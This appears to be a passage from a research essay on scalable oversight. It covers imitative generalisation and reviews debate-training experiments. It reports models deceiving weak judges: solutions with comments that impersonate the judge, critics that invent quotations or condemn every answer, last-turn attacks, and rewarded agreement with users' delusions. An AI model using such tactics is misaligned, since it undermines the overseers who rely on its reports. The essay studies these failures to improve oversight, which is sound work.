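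*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an explanation by Beth Barnes, illustrates a simple version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in a new, unlabelled set are on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean a husky, which works perfectly on the old photographs but fails on the new ones. The method avoids this as follows.

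1. A search produces candidate instructions, *z*, for labelling photographs.
2. Each candidate gets a score, log Prior(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*|*x*, *z*). Prior(*z*) is how plausible people find the instructions. *P*(*y*|*x*, *z*) is the probability that people following them would give old photograph *x* its correct label *y*. Models that imitate human judgment supply both numbers.
3. People use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs.
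4. A model trains on that sample and labels the rest.

"A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "white pixels at the bottom" fit the old photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both. If people find the description of the dog a thousand times as plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the search ranks it higher. The final model never has to apply what it learned from photographs of snow to photographs of grass, because it trains on the new photographs, so *K* is 1 in the earlier bound on errors after a change in the mix of questions.

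For code review, *z* might be a long set of notes on how software behaves. People would use the notes to answer a sample of questions about storage engines, perhaps with debaters helping them find the relevant passages. But the method needs that sample in advance. Developers can photograph dogs on grass before releasing an image classifier, whereas a dishonest debater chooses its questions later and can pick ones unlike any in the sample.

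Barnes describes the method as a research proposal with serious open questions. Searching through long texts is hard because there is no gradient to show which small changes would improve them. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words efficiently. People learn dog breeds more easily from pictures than from descriptions, and it is unclear what readable instructions for predicting how proteins fold would look like. One alternative is to let *z* include a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but the notes could be wrong. Labelling the network's snow detector "husky" would fit the old photographs as well as labelling it "snow", so people would have to notice that the detector does not respond to ears and fur.

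*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes a related experiment in which training changes a model's written instructions instead of its weights. In two of three settings, no instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of what a network learns may therefore be hard to write down. The search for instructions may also have been too weak, since it found better ones when given examples from a model that had already learned the task. All three settings were designed to reward bad behaviour, such as agreeing with users' delusions, so they provide little evidence about knowledge of obscure subjects.

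### What debate-training experiments have measured

The main debate-training experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested whether debate makes models more accurate on familiar kinds of questions. None of them tested debaters on a type of question left out of training, and none produced an opponent that had learned to steer the debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, run at Google DeepMind. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker, fixed model voted eight times on whether her answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

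Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. This didn't happen with Bob, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last of these.

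The test problems were a random half of the collection that also supplied the training problems. They were new to the model but matched the training problems in kind and proportion, so *K* was about 1. The results are good evidence that debate training carries over to new examples of the kinds of question the model has practised, but they don't cover the storage engine.

The experiment does provide some evidence about the autocurriculum. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training to see whether later versions beat earlier ones. Bob stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies, as they might if Bob kept switching between new tricks and old ones. But the self-play argument relies on the challenges continuing to get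 harder, and they seem to have stopped doing so early in training.

Bob mostly aimed his tactics at the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited him to 150 words, which leaves little room to explain an unfamiliar subject. Against an even weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Like the coder's bluff, an invented quotation takes one sentence, but anyone could check it against the solution.

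The researchers also instructed the debaters to mislead. Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, but Bob kept bluffing when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues consider this a fairly mild test, and an instruction to mislead is much weaker than training a debater to find subjects its opponent doesn't know.

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a research update on a smaller project, describes a similar pattern. A 30-billion-parameter model learned to debate competition maths problems in front of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The larger model's accuracy on held-out problems rose, although the report covers only one dataset and one run of each method. The critic learned to strongly condemn every solution. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution was correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could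 no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A critic that can win with emphatic language doesn't need to steer the debate toward subjects unfamiliar to its opponent. Such steering may therefore appear only after better judges have made easier tactics useless, so its absence from experiments so far is weak evidence that it won't appear later.

Experiments that use less compute and don't change the debaters' weights can't settle the matter either. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by sampling several arguments and keeping the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, it found that a critic improves accuracy but optimising the critic adds little. This method can find only tactics the model already uses fairly often. If the model would steer to a suitable subject once in a million attempts, a sample of 64 attempts has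 less than a 0.01% chance of including one that does.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also studies debate without training. On programming and abstract puzzles, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and not at all in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them. An unfamiliar subject could remove the critic's advantage, but the experiment didn't test this.

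Guan and Hou came closest to training a debater to steer a debate. In their version of prover-estimator debate, the prover earned rewards for choosing subclaims on which the estimator's probabilities were wrong. The estimator trained on the correct answers to those subclaims, so in principle it could have learned to correct each weakness the prover found. The questions were about long reading passages, and the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

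Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The matching prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed during training. Its subclaims were often barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and included no test with deliberately hidden flaws. The prover had an incentive to steer the debate but never learned how, so the estimator never had to adapt.
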